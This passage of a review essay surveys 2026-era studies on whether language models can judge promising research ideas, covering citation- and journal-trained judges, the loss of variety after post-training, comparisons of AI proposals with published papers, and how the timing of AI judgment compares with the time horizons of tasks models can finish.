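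Leakage could also help, because the main test uses papers from before 2025. GPT-5.4 has probably read many of them, along with later papers that build on them. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.15 between how well 17 models remembered papers and how often those papers were cited. The correlation was stronger for papers from 2024 than for papers from 2023, even though the 2024 papers had almost no citations when developers trained the models. Memorised citation counts can't explain this difference, but early discussion of promising papers could. Recall may therefore have raised GPT-5.4's score a little, and Tong and colleagues do not report how it did on newer papers.

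### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues also used citations to train models, with a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. It works as follows.

1. A program pairs papers from the same category and about the same date, drawn from 2.1 million preprints. The more cited paper must have at least eight more citations, and the other at least 30% fewer. This produced 720,341 training pairs.
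2. A model reads a pair and answers eight times, writing out its reasoning each time. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is the answer's reward. If three of the eight answers are right, this comes to about +1.3 for each right answer and −0.8 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair.
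4. The finished judge then helps to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes eight follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, making 28 comparisons, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven rivals that it beats.

A small model with 4 billion weights from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, improved as a judge from 58.1% to 77.3% on the main test. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the training pairs, it improved from 64.7% to 80.9%. A model with 30 billion weights rose from 69.7% to 82.7% on the main test, about level with GPT-5.4.

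Leakage cannot account for these gains, because the smaller model improved from 68.6% to 80.4% on 194 pairs of papers that appeared after Alibaba had released both models. However, the citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, so they measure at most a year and a half of attention. A judge could do well on them and still be poor at recognising work that matters in twenty years.

The strict scoring also makes some of the gains look larger than they are. The smallest Qwen model scored 5.3% before training, far below the 25% expected from coin-flipping, because it tended to contradict itself when the order changed. Training raised its score to 61.9%, and much of that rise must have come from learning to give the same answer in both orders. The 4-billion-weight model started well above 25%, so this affects its gain less.

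The evidence for the idea generator is weaker. After training, the larger version's ideas beat the untrained version's in 81.5% of comparisons. But when the researchers used an untrained judge in step 4, the generator still won 73.0%, so most of its improvement over 50% did not depend on learning from citations. Three other language models picked the winners by predicting which idea would get more citations, and nobody tried any of the ideas. The generator may only have learned to write abstracts that language models rate highly.

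### Sorting ideas into journal tiers

Citations arrive long after someone decides to pursue an idea, so *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used an earlier signal, a journal's decision to accept the paper. The study turned articles from eight fields into short research pitches that left out the results, authors and journal. A judge placed each pitch in one of four tiers, from exceptional to limited, and the standing of the journal that had published the article determined the correct tier.

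The management test had 120 pitches, 30 in each tier, and included human judges as well. The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and the junior panel was 174 early-career researchers.

| Judge | Pitches placed in the correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Eleven frontier models, on average | 31.1% |
| Individual junior researchers, on average | 31.7% |
| Individual experts, on average | 36.2% |
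| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven models | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion weights | 59.2% |

The experts' majority votes exclude ties, so their figure covers only 89 of the pitches. About three experts rated each one, and a larger panel might have done better. The experts disagreed a great deal about which tier a pitch belonged in but agreed moderately on which pitches were better than others.

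Gong and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on 4,479 management pitches labelled with their tiers, which took about an hour on a single chip. In the other seven fields, they trained on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches. Scores for the best fine-tuned model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged 34.3% and 30.9% over all eight fields.

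The fine-tuned models' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. They averaged 94.6% accuracy on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. The experts' confidence had no clear relation to their accuracy, and GPT-5.5 was severely overconfident.

Many of the general models' errors came from using only part of the scale. Six of the eleven never rated a management pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. The models did much better when they only had to pick the better of two pitches. GPT-5.2 was right in 78.7% of 300 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77.3% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 74.0%.

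Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was close to chance at naming tiers but scored 76.0% at comparing pitches. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 55.0% and 84.3%. In comparisons, the model therefore had about three-quarters of its final advantage over guessing before fine-tuning.

The 31.1% evidently understates how much general models know about which management ideas are promising. They mainly lack a sense of the field's cutoffs for quality. A laboratory could still have a model pick the best of twenty proposals by comparing them, but deciding whether any is good enough to fund would require knowing those cutoffs.

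### Wide knowledge and specific examples

The tier results are a problem for the argument from breadth. The published record clearly contains usable information about which ideas a field will value, and frontier models have read more of that record than any editor. Yet they barely use this information when asked to grade an idea, while a model with 4 billion weights can use it after a few thousand examples. Extended reasoning does not make up for the missing examples. Across all eight fields, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with it and 32.3% without it.

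Judgment can also improve without any gain in knowledge. Tong and colleagues gave their models SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, before and after training them to judge papers. The 4-billion-weight model answered 7.2% correctly before training and 6.9% afterwards. Its score on SciJudgeBench, however, rose by 19 points, to about four points behind GPT-5.4, which presumably knows far more. SimpleQA does not specifically test scientific knowledge, but the training pairs contained only titles, abstracts and dates, so they could not have taught the model much science in depth.

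Tong and colleagues came close to the fair test of breadth, in which model size stays fixed and only the range of fields changes. They trained the same models once on pairs from computer science alone and once on pairs from every field. The 4-billion-weight model scored as follows.

| Field of the test papers | Untrained | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 58.1% | 75.4% | 78.6% |
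| Mathematics | 71.1% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Physics | 51.8% | 60.6% | 74.1% |
| Other fields | 55.8% | 65.9% | 75.5% |

Examples from other fields added little to the models' judgment of computer science. They raised the computer science score by about one point on average across the eight models, and two models did slightly worse. The gain may not be due to breadth, because the full set had more than nine times as many pairs as the computer science set. The experiment also varied the breadth of the examples, not the breadth of the models' earlier training.

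Judgment learned in one field partly carries over to others. Training on computer science gave the model about 9 of the 22 points it could gain in physics. On biology papers, which were missing even from the full training set, it improved only from 53.1% to 56.3%, and with 160 pairs that gain could be luck. Gong and colleagues' management judges lost most of their advantage in other social sciences. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.4% there, about the same as an untrained frontier model, while the much larger GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9%.

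Cutting the pitches to about 50 words also lowered GPT-4.1's score less than that of the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. In management, GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while GPT-4.1 nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. A large general model therefore seems to be a better starting point for a judge that will evaluate unfamiliar material, which is roughly what the weak claim predicts. The cause may be size as much as breadth of knowledge, since the two models differ in both.

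Predictions of experimental results show a similar pattern. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same pairs of ideas as GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%, far short of GPT-4.1's 77%. They also counted contradictory answers as wrong, so the scores of about 50% for models without fine-tuning may understate their ability. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan later had models predict which of two ideas had scored higher on a particular benchmark (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026). GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time without fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time. The ideas came from public leaderboards, so the results may even have been in GPT-5's training data.

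A model can also get its examples from a prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had Claude Opus 5 rank proposed changes to AI systems by how much each would help. When the model had only its general knowledge, its rankings correlated with the measured results at 0.51 on average across five research projects. That is well above chance, and better than the earlier results for untrained models would suggest. When the prompt included records of previous experiments from the same project, the correlation rose to 0.77.

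Wang and colleagues then compared 13 models on one of the projects. The worst model with the records (0.64) did slightly better than the best model without them (0.62). Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding the records at low effort raised it to 0.89. Records from other projects also helped, but less. Most of these proposals were for changes within a project, so they test tactical judgment more than judgment about what to study.

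### Fashion and prestige

A judge that predicts citations or journal rank may have learned only what is fashionable. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, argue that both measures reflect author fame, venue prestige and professional networks more than research quality. Using journal rank instead of citations avoids the wait for citations to accumulate, but it rewards the judge for predicting prestige.

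Author fame explains only part of what the citation judges learned. Tong and colleagues also tested them on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, and on 245 pairs on very similar topics. Training improved the two main Qwen models by 8 to 12 points on these sets, compared with 13 and 19 points on the main test. The judges also got better at predicting conference reviewers' scores, although each of those pairs compared a paper from the top tenth with one from the bottom tenth.

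It is harder to rule out that the judge was recognising fashionable subjects. The 30-billion-weight judge had trained only on citations, but it also correctly identified which of two papers had received more attention online, in news, blogs and social media, in 86.3% of pairs. That is slightly more often than it was right about citations. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the pairs differ, but we would expect this result from a judge that had learned to recognise popular subjects.

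The journal test has a similar weakness, because journals differ in subject as well as standing. Gong and colleagues had about 240 training pitches for each of their 19 management journals, enough for a model to learn what each tends to publish. In other fields, the limited tier could include specialised journals and journals that fit the field poorly. The sociology list, for example, included titles on tourism and hospitality, so a model might rate a pitch about hotels low because of its subject rather than the quality of its idea.

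Gong and colleagues argue that if surface cues were enough, untrained models would score further above chance. But an untrained model has had no chance to learn which subjects go with which tier on a particular list of journals, so its low score does not show that the fine-tuned model avoided such cues. In separate checks, they excluded the most obvious subject mismatches, though smaller differences in subject would remain.

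Standards also change. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. The version trained on older papers rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising competition for space in the best journals, which can push an idea of the same quality into a lower tier.

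Using more proxies helps somewhat. *SciImpact* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven measures, including patents, prizes and software downloads, to build 215,928 pairs across 19 fields. When one paper in a pair had won its author a Nobel Prize, the other was by the same scientist, so a model could not identify the winning paper from the author's name. Fine-tuning again let a 4-billion-parameter model beat larger models that had not been fine-tuned, including OpenAI's o4-mini, though the study did not cover the strongest models available at the time. Prize-winning papers are also famous, and a model's training data is likely to mention the prize.

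A proxy can stop measuring judgment altogether. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers in six disciplines with an index built partly from publication data, and most of the ten models it covers did better when they could use bibliometric tools. Looking up a paper's record is a reasonable way to estimate such an index, but an idea that is still only a proposal has no record yet.

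These proxies are defensible for most ideas, because research is a collective activity and an idea nobody takes up has little effect, however good it is. This defense is weakest for very unusual ideas, which grant reviewers marked down in a study by Boudreau and colleagues. A laboratory might also most want a second opinion on those ideas.

### Choosing a project's next step

Trehan and Chopra avoid both proxies by comparing models' choices with those of the researchers who did the work. In their study, a model read about a machine-learning project's goal and its results so far, then chose between two directions for the next stage. The project's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. The study used 80 pairs from 19 recent papers, and each model saw every pair in both orders. Random guessing would match the authors in both orders 25% of the time.

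The eight models chose the same direction as the authors in both orders in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs. They chose the other direction in both orders in 15.0% to 36.2%, and in the rest their choice changed with the order. A program that chose the direction closer in meaning to the project's description would have matched the authors in 80% of pairs, more than any of the models.

Agreeing with the authors doesn't make a choice right, because researchers suggest future work for many reasons, including the equipment they have, and the direction from the other paper might be better. Trehan and Chopra therefore report agreement rather than accuracy. In a small pilot, ten people made 95 choices on 23 of the pairs and agreed with the authors 61.1% of the time. Each person saw a pair in only one order. Scored on one order per pair, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, would have agreed with the authors about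 76% of the time, but that figure covers the full set of pairs.

Newer models do not seem to have solved this kind of problem. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on choices that come up during long tasks. The models averaged 50.9% and 50.8% on its two kinds of research choice, which is about what guessing would score if each choice had two options.

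The models in the study by Trehan and Chopra also tended to disagree with the authors on the same pairs. If they had disagreed independently at the same overall rate, at least one model would have preferred the other direction in both orders on about 73 of the 80 pairs, and four or more would have done so on about 11. The actual numbers were 45 and 24. The other direction may simply have been better in some of these pairs, but the models may also share preferences that the authors did not have. A laboratory that asked all eight models for advice would get fewer than eight independent opinions.

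The models most often departed from the authors' recommendations by choosing a new method over work on data or infrastructure (55 of 169 cases). They also repeatedly chose to test whether a result would scale up or generalise. Trehan and Chopra did not adjust for how often each kind of direction was on offer, so these counts do not establish a general preference. In one pair, researchers who had developed an efficient way to adapt language models wanted to build it into existing software. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, both dismissed this as engineering and chose to test how well the method generalised. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the researchers, because using the method would show whether it was worth having.

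## Why AI research proposals resemble one another

Laboratories that want research directions from a model often ask it to write them, as well as to choose between ones written by people. A common complaint is that the model's proposals are generic. Each seems reasonable, but a hundred of them look much alike. This is a serious objection to the idea that wide knowledge gives AI early research judgment, because a model that has absorbed the whole literature may have mainly learned what is usual in it.

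### How training favours the usual answer

A language model is first trained to predict text, so it learns roughly how often each continuation follows a given opening. When it writes a research proposal, it therefore suggests common approaches often and rare ones seldom. This alone does not make its proposals narrower than the literature. If 20% of papers on a problem use some approach, a model that has learned that frequency correctly will propose it about 20% of the time.

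Later training makes the common answers more common still. In preference training, developers reward a model for answers that people prefer, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically prefer familiar text. Suppose that an approach has probability *p* before this training, that its familiarity adds α log *p* to the reward, and that developers penalise departures from the original model with strength β. If the approaches are otherwise equally good, training pushes their probabilities towards values proportional to *pᵏ*, where

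*k* = 1 + α/β

When α is twice β, *k* is 3, so training cubes each share and then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Approach | Share before | Cube | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| B | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
| C | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

The chance that two independent proposals use the same approach rises from 38% to 64%. The chance that at least one of ten proposals uses approach C falls from 89% to 40%. The value of *k* is invented, but any value above 1 would raise the first chance and lower the second. A similar tendency to favour typical answers might help explain why models give most ideas a novelty score near the middle of the scale.

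*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much variety real models lose. The researchers used Olmo 3, a family of small open models whose makers released copies from each stage of training, and collected 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. Answers from the two fully trained versions varied in meaning only 34% and 38% as much as the original model's.

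Preference training was not always the main cause of lost variety. It removed 23 percentage points of variety from one version but only 4 from the other. The second version had already lost 62 points when it learned from worked examples written by only two other models. A third group of models skipped both stages, learned directly from rewards, mostly for correct answers, and kept 93% of their variety.

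Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. Stories became more alike in meaning even as their vocabulary became more varied. An AI judge still preferred them to the original model's stories more than 97% of the time, so a developer who looked at one answer at a time would see the improvement but miss the loss of variety.

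The model in the worked example retains its knowledge of approach C. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that a model can often state how answers should be distributed but fail to produce them in those proportions. Similar proposals are therefore poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge of the alternatives, though they do show that having the knowledge is not enough to make a model use it.

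### Repetition within and across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

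*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the similarity across models to overlapping web text, the shared goal of predicting the next word, and similar fine-tuning.

But the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their score. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the data from Jiang and colleagues scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

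Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since ancient Greece, so the figure means little unless we know how many people would give the same answer.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. They then measured the average distance between different people's responses and between different models' responses. A higher number means more variety.

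| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of words, each suggested by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' responses were about as original as the people's, scoring slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the word chain. They were less varied only as a group, so rating ideas one by one would not have revealed the difference. On a larger set of objects, five models from Meta's Llama family were almost as varied (0.441) as models from unrelated companies (0.445), which suggests that switching companies adds little variety. But these models were from 2024, and thinking of uses for a fork is a very different task from planning research.

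### Ninety thousand proposals and the papers of 2026

The most direct evidence about research comes from *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), which tested whether models given the literature up to the end of 2025 would propose the research that people published in 2026. It covered machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will change.

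1. For each area, the researchers collected between about 30,000 and 95,000 papers from 2025 or earlier. They also collected the area's papers from January to August 2026, between 1,136 and 5,188 of them.
2. An AI agent searched the older papers and wrote one proposal in at most 20 steps. It could cite only papers it had found there.
3. Some agents chose their own direction and others received a topic. A third group saw a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, while a fourth received topics and could also read proposals that other agents had already written.
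4. A program compared the proposals' citations with those of the 2026 papers. For ideas, a language model summarised each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and decided which parts matched.

Rarer matches count for more. A part's weight is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part. In machine learning systems, 28.3% of papers share a problem with another paper but 4.0% share an approach, so a matching problem has a weight of 1.8 and a matching approach has a weight of 4.6.

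The researchers also scored each 2026 paper against the others, which gives a human level for comparison. On average, other papers matched about 12% of a paper's idea by weight, while AI proposals matched about 2%. The models reached 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on citations, and no group of proposals reached half the human level on either measure.

The human level is a demanding standard, partly because researchers who published in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring, and some papers continued earlier work by the same group. Human papers also far outnumbered the 300 proposals in a typical group, which gave each paper more chances of a match. To account for this, Zhong and colleagues had two models write as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times the usual number. Matching rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level. The study covered more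 than 90,000 proposals in all.

The choice of models may matter more, since a frontier model might do better. The six were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon, which include no OpenAI model and none from the top of Anthropic's or Google's range. More recent training did not help within this group. The four models that may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training reached 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two older models.

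The proposals were also repetitive. Zhong and colleagues labelled the tasks in 1,136 proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1,136 human papers, all on automated research. When its agents chose their own directions, they covered 36 tasks, compared with 200 in the human papers. The ten most common tasks made up 94% of the labels on the proposals and 44% of those on the papers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite proposed a new method at least 99% of the time in every area, so it almost never proposed datasets, theory or studies of existing systems.

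Showing the agents a list of common tasks and methods in their field barely helped. DeepSeek's agents covered 39 tasks with the list and 36 without it. Giving them topics raised the number to 125, and letting them also read one another's proposals raised it to 192. The agents seem to have needed a reason to choose differently from one another more than they needed further information about the field.

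### Good problems and missing approaches

Zhong and colleagues published results for two of the models broken down by each part of an idea. The shares of 2026 papers with a match, averaged over the four areas and the four kinds of instruction, were as follows:

| Part of the idea | Another 2026 paper | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
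| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | under 0.1% |

Models matched human papers on the problem much more often than on the approach. This partly supports the argument from breadth. Papers often state what remains unsolved, so a model can learn a field's open problems by reading, but an approach that will work is less likely to be written down.

But human papers also share problems far more often than approaches, because an approach is more specific. Compared with the human level, Llama did about as well on approaches (31%) as on problems (26%), while DeepSeek fell from 8% on problems to 5% on approaches and 1% on research plans. The evidence that models are especially weak at choosing an approach therefore comes mostly from DeepSeek.

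Labels from automated research show a similar pattern. When DeepSeek's agents had topics and could read one another's work, their proposals included tasks that made up about 94% of the task labels on human papers and methods that made up 91% of the method labels. The agents used nearly all the tasks and methods that people used but combined them differently, covering only half of the human pairings of a task with a method. These coverage figures are slightly inflated because each proposal had more labels than a human paper did.

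One case involved models that contain many specialised "expert" networks and use only a few at a time. Fetching an expert that is not in fast memory causes a delay. In a 2026 paper, researchers reduced the delay by retraining the component that picks the experts so that it reused recent ones. Qwen3.8-27B wrote two proposals for this problem. One would leave the model unchanged and add software to predict which experts it would need, while the other would retrain the same component as the human paper. Qwen could evidently generate the human approach, but a laboratory with both proposals would still have had to choose between them.

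### Bridges and syntheses

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, July 2026) gives a clearer picture of what models propose instead. The researchers started with 11,683 papers from leading machine-learning conferences and from *Nature Communications*, which publishes work from across the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed a research idea.

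A language model sorted every idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of contribution it made, with seven categories for each. The largest difference was in ideas that bridge separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, which made up 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Ideas that mainly synthesized existing work made up 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'.

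Chen and colleagues also summarized the ideas of two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in one sentence each and compared the main verbs with those in summaries of the human ideas. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the models' summaries and 2.4% of the human ones, while "replace" was the main verb in 0.9% of the models' and 9.1% of the human ones. People more often changed one part of an existing method, while the models combined a popular technique with something closely related. Given the same earlier papers, the two models also produced ideas closer in meaning to each other than either was to the human idea.

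Breadth may contribute to this habit. Unlike a specialist who knows one literature, a model that knows them all can connect almost anything. Such connections can be useful. Uzzi and colleagues found more highly cited papers among those with some unusual combinations. Swanson's fish-oil argument also connected separate literatures, but it relied on specific findings about the blood. A proposal to integrate two methods may have no such reason for combining them.

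Giving models more information or more reasoning made the imbalance worse. When models worked from their own summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, their ideas moved further from the human pattern. Turning on extended reasoning raised the share of bridging ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These results suggest that better use of the literature is not enough to produce better-balanced ideas.

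The design of the study probably exaggerates the difference. The instructions told models to identify gaps across several papers, which encourages ideas that combine them, whereas a human author may have started from a failed experiment or a puzzling result. Chen and colleagues tried other wordings and found the same preference, but every version still started from a small set of related papers. They also had a language model summarise the human ideas by describing how each paper departed from earlier work, which may have made those ideas seem less like combinations of existing work.

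Ideas from a narrow range can still be good. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better than the human papers for identifying a specific obstacle and avoiding generic wording, even though nearly half or more of its ideas were bridges.

In the choices Trehan and Chopra studied, the models sometimes replaced new methods with work on data or infrastructure and sometimes did the reverse. They shifted more consistently towards scaling up or generalising.

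### Better scores in crowded areas

If models depend on familiar patterns, they should do better research where the literature is dense. In May 2026, Zampa tested this in *Following the Crowd*, using papers from a University of Zurich project in which AI agents write complete studies of economic policy. An AI judge compares these papers and papers from leading economics journals in pairs, and each paper gets an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess. The data covered 981 AI-written papers and 41 human ones.

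To measure how crowded a paper's subject was, Zampa compared its abstract with about 1.7 million economics abstracts and found the 100 closest. Each neighbour added

exp((*s* − 1)/τ)

to the score, where *s* is its similarity to the paper and τ controls how quickly the contribution shrinks with distance. At the main setting, τ = 0.1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds only 0.05. A high score therefore requires many close neighbours.

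Among AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in crowding was associated with a rating 45 points higher. In the usual Elo system, that would give a paper about a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival. The difference is noticeable but small compared with the 480-point gap between the average human and AI papers. For human papers, the estimated increase was 11 points, which Zampa could not distinguish from zero.

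That second result is weak because it rests on only 41 human papers. Its 95% confidence interval, −34 to 56 points, includes the 45 points found for AI papers. A direct test of whether crowding mattered more for AI papers was inconclusive with Elo ratings but gave a clear answer with a more cautious rating that allows for uncertainty.

The judge may also have preferred familiar subjects. Zampa argues that such a preference should have helped human papers in crowded areas too, but the sample is too small to show that it didn't. The human papers also came from top journals, where even work on an unusual subject has passed a demanding review. The ratings cover finished papers, so they reflect both the choice of question and the quality of the analysis. An agent might have chosen an excellent question in a sparse area and then analyzed it badly because it had few examples to follow.

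Training a system on such ratings would still reward it for moving towards crowded subjects. Its average score might rise while it explored less of economics.

### The objection about conformity

Comparing AI proposals with published papers could penalise original ideas, because a good idea that nobody published would get no credit in *IdeaTaste*. The 2026 papers also cover only eight months, so an idea a year ahead of its field would look like a failure. Zhong and colleagues accept that a match does not prove an idea is good and that the lack of a match does not prove it is bad.

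Their own results strengthen the objection. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon matched fewer than the other three models and got the highest ratings. Matching was a bad guide to which of these models wrote the best proposals, perhaps because vague proposals are easier to match.

The expert review answers the objection better. Eleven reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which, and each document received two reviews. Half the proposals matched a 2026 paper in some way. The table shows the average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

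| Rating | 2026 papers | Matching proposals | Non-matching proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |

Reviewers gave the proposals that didn't match human research about the same overall rating as those that did, and thought them less likely to succeed. This suggests that the non-matching proposals were not, on average, opportunities that human researchers had neglected.

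The comparison between proposals and papers is flawed because reviewers saw each document's abstract, and a finished paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked. Proposals have no results to report, which could explain some of the gap in expected success, but not the difference between the two groups of proposals. Reviewers also thought the document came from AI in 86% of reviews of proposals, compared with 39% of reviews of papers, so many of them may have marked proposals down for that reason.

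Reviewers can also share a field's prejudices, including the wariness of very novel proposals that Boudreau and colleagues found. An average is also a poor guide to the few best proposals, and a laboratory with money for one project needs only one good idea. The review weakens the claim that models are producing overlooked ideas in large numbers, but 48 non-matching proposals are too few to rule out an occasional excellent one.

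### Widening the spread

If models can produce more approaches than they usually propose, better instructions might get them to propose the others. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers at once, each with its probability, instead of asking for one answer many times. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* has a model write a random string of characters and use it to pick an answer. Both methods increase variety, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked no better than asking for all the answers the model could produce.

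Some of the gain in variety may be superficial. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be as original and bold as possible, the variety of uses they suggested for objects rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people.

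Developers can also train models to give more varied answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives a model special markers for different kinds of answer and trains it to respond differently to each. *PRISM* (2026) likewise trains models to produce variety on demand, and reports that this keeps their attempts at mathematics and programming problems from becoming too similar during later training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tests how closely small models can learn the true spread of answers in artificial languages, where every probability is known. These results make it less likely that wide knowledge unavoidably leads to generic output, though variety in mathematical solutions may not carry over to research directions.

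More variety would not be enough, however. In automated research, assigning topics to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's agents raised the diversity of their ideas from 12.9 to 62.2 on a 100-point scale, but the share of human ideas they matched fell from 2.2% to 2.1%. K2 Horizon's agents came closest to human variety in machine learning systems, where, given topics and access to one another's proposals, they scored 84.6 for diversity against 85.0 for the human papers. They matched 1.3% of the human ideas by weight, while the human papers matched 13.6% of one another's.

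## The order in which judgment and execution have arrived

The argument from breadth predicts that models' research judgment will become useful before they can carry out long projects. Weak proposals alone do not refute this, because models might be even worse at carrying out research. Enough results with known dates now exist to check the predicted order.

| Date | Execution | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
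| March 2024 | Software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes | |
| Early 2025 | Tasks of about 90 minutes | |
| Mid-2025 | | A fine-tuned model beats experts at predicting which of two ideas will do better in experiments |
| November 2025 | Tasks of about 5 hours | At moments when a researcher took a detour, a judge prefers the model's next step 51% of the time |
| Early 2026 | Tasks of about 12 hours | |
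| April 2026 | Tasks of at least 16 hours; agents far outscore two researchers on weak supervision | The same figure reaches 64% |
| August 2026 | | The best model agrees with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of safety proposals |
| September and October 2026 | Agents write computer-checked versions of two famous proofs | |
| November 2026 | Tasks of about a work week | Evaluators find none of the AI-designed tests they scored useful |

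The mid-2025 forecasting system by Wen, Si and colleagues fits the prediction best, because frontier models could then manage software tasks of only a few hours. But the system's judgment came from fine-tuning as well as wide knowledge.

### How long a task models can finish

The task lengths come mostly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon would therefore fail about half of the tasks that take people 12 hours.

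*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week by November 2026. If that means 40 hours, the horizon had grown 600-fold since March 2024.

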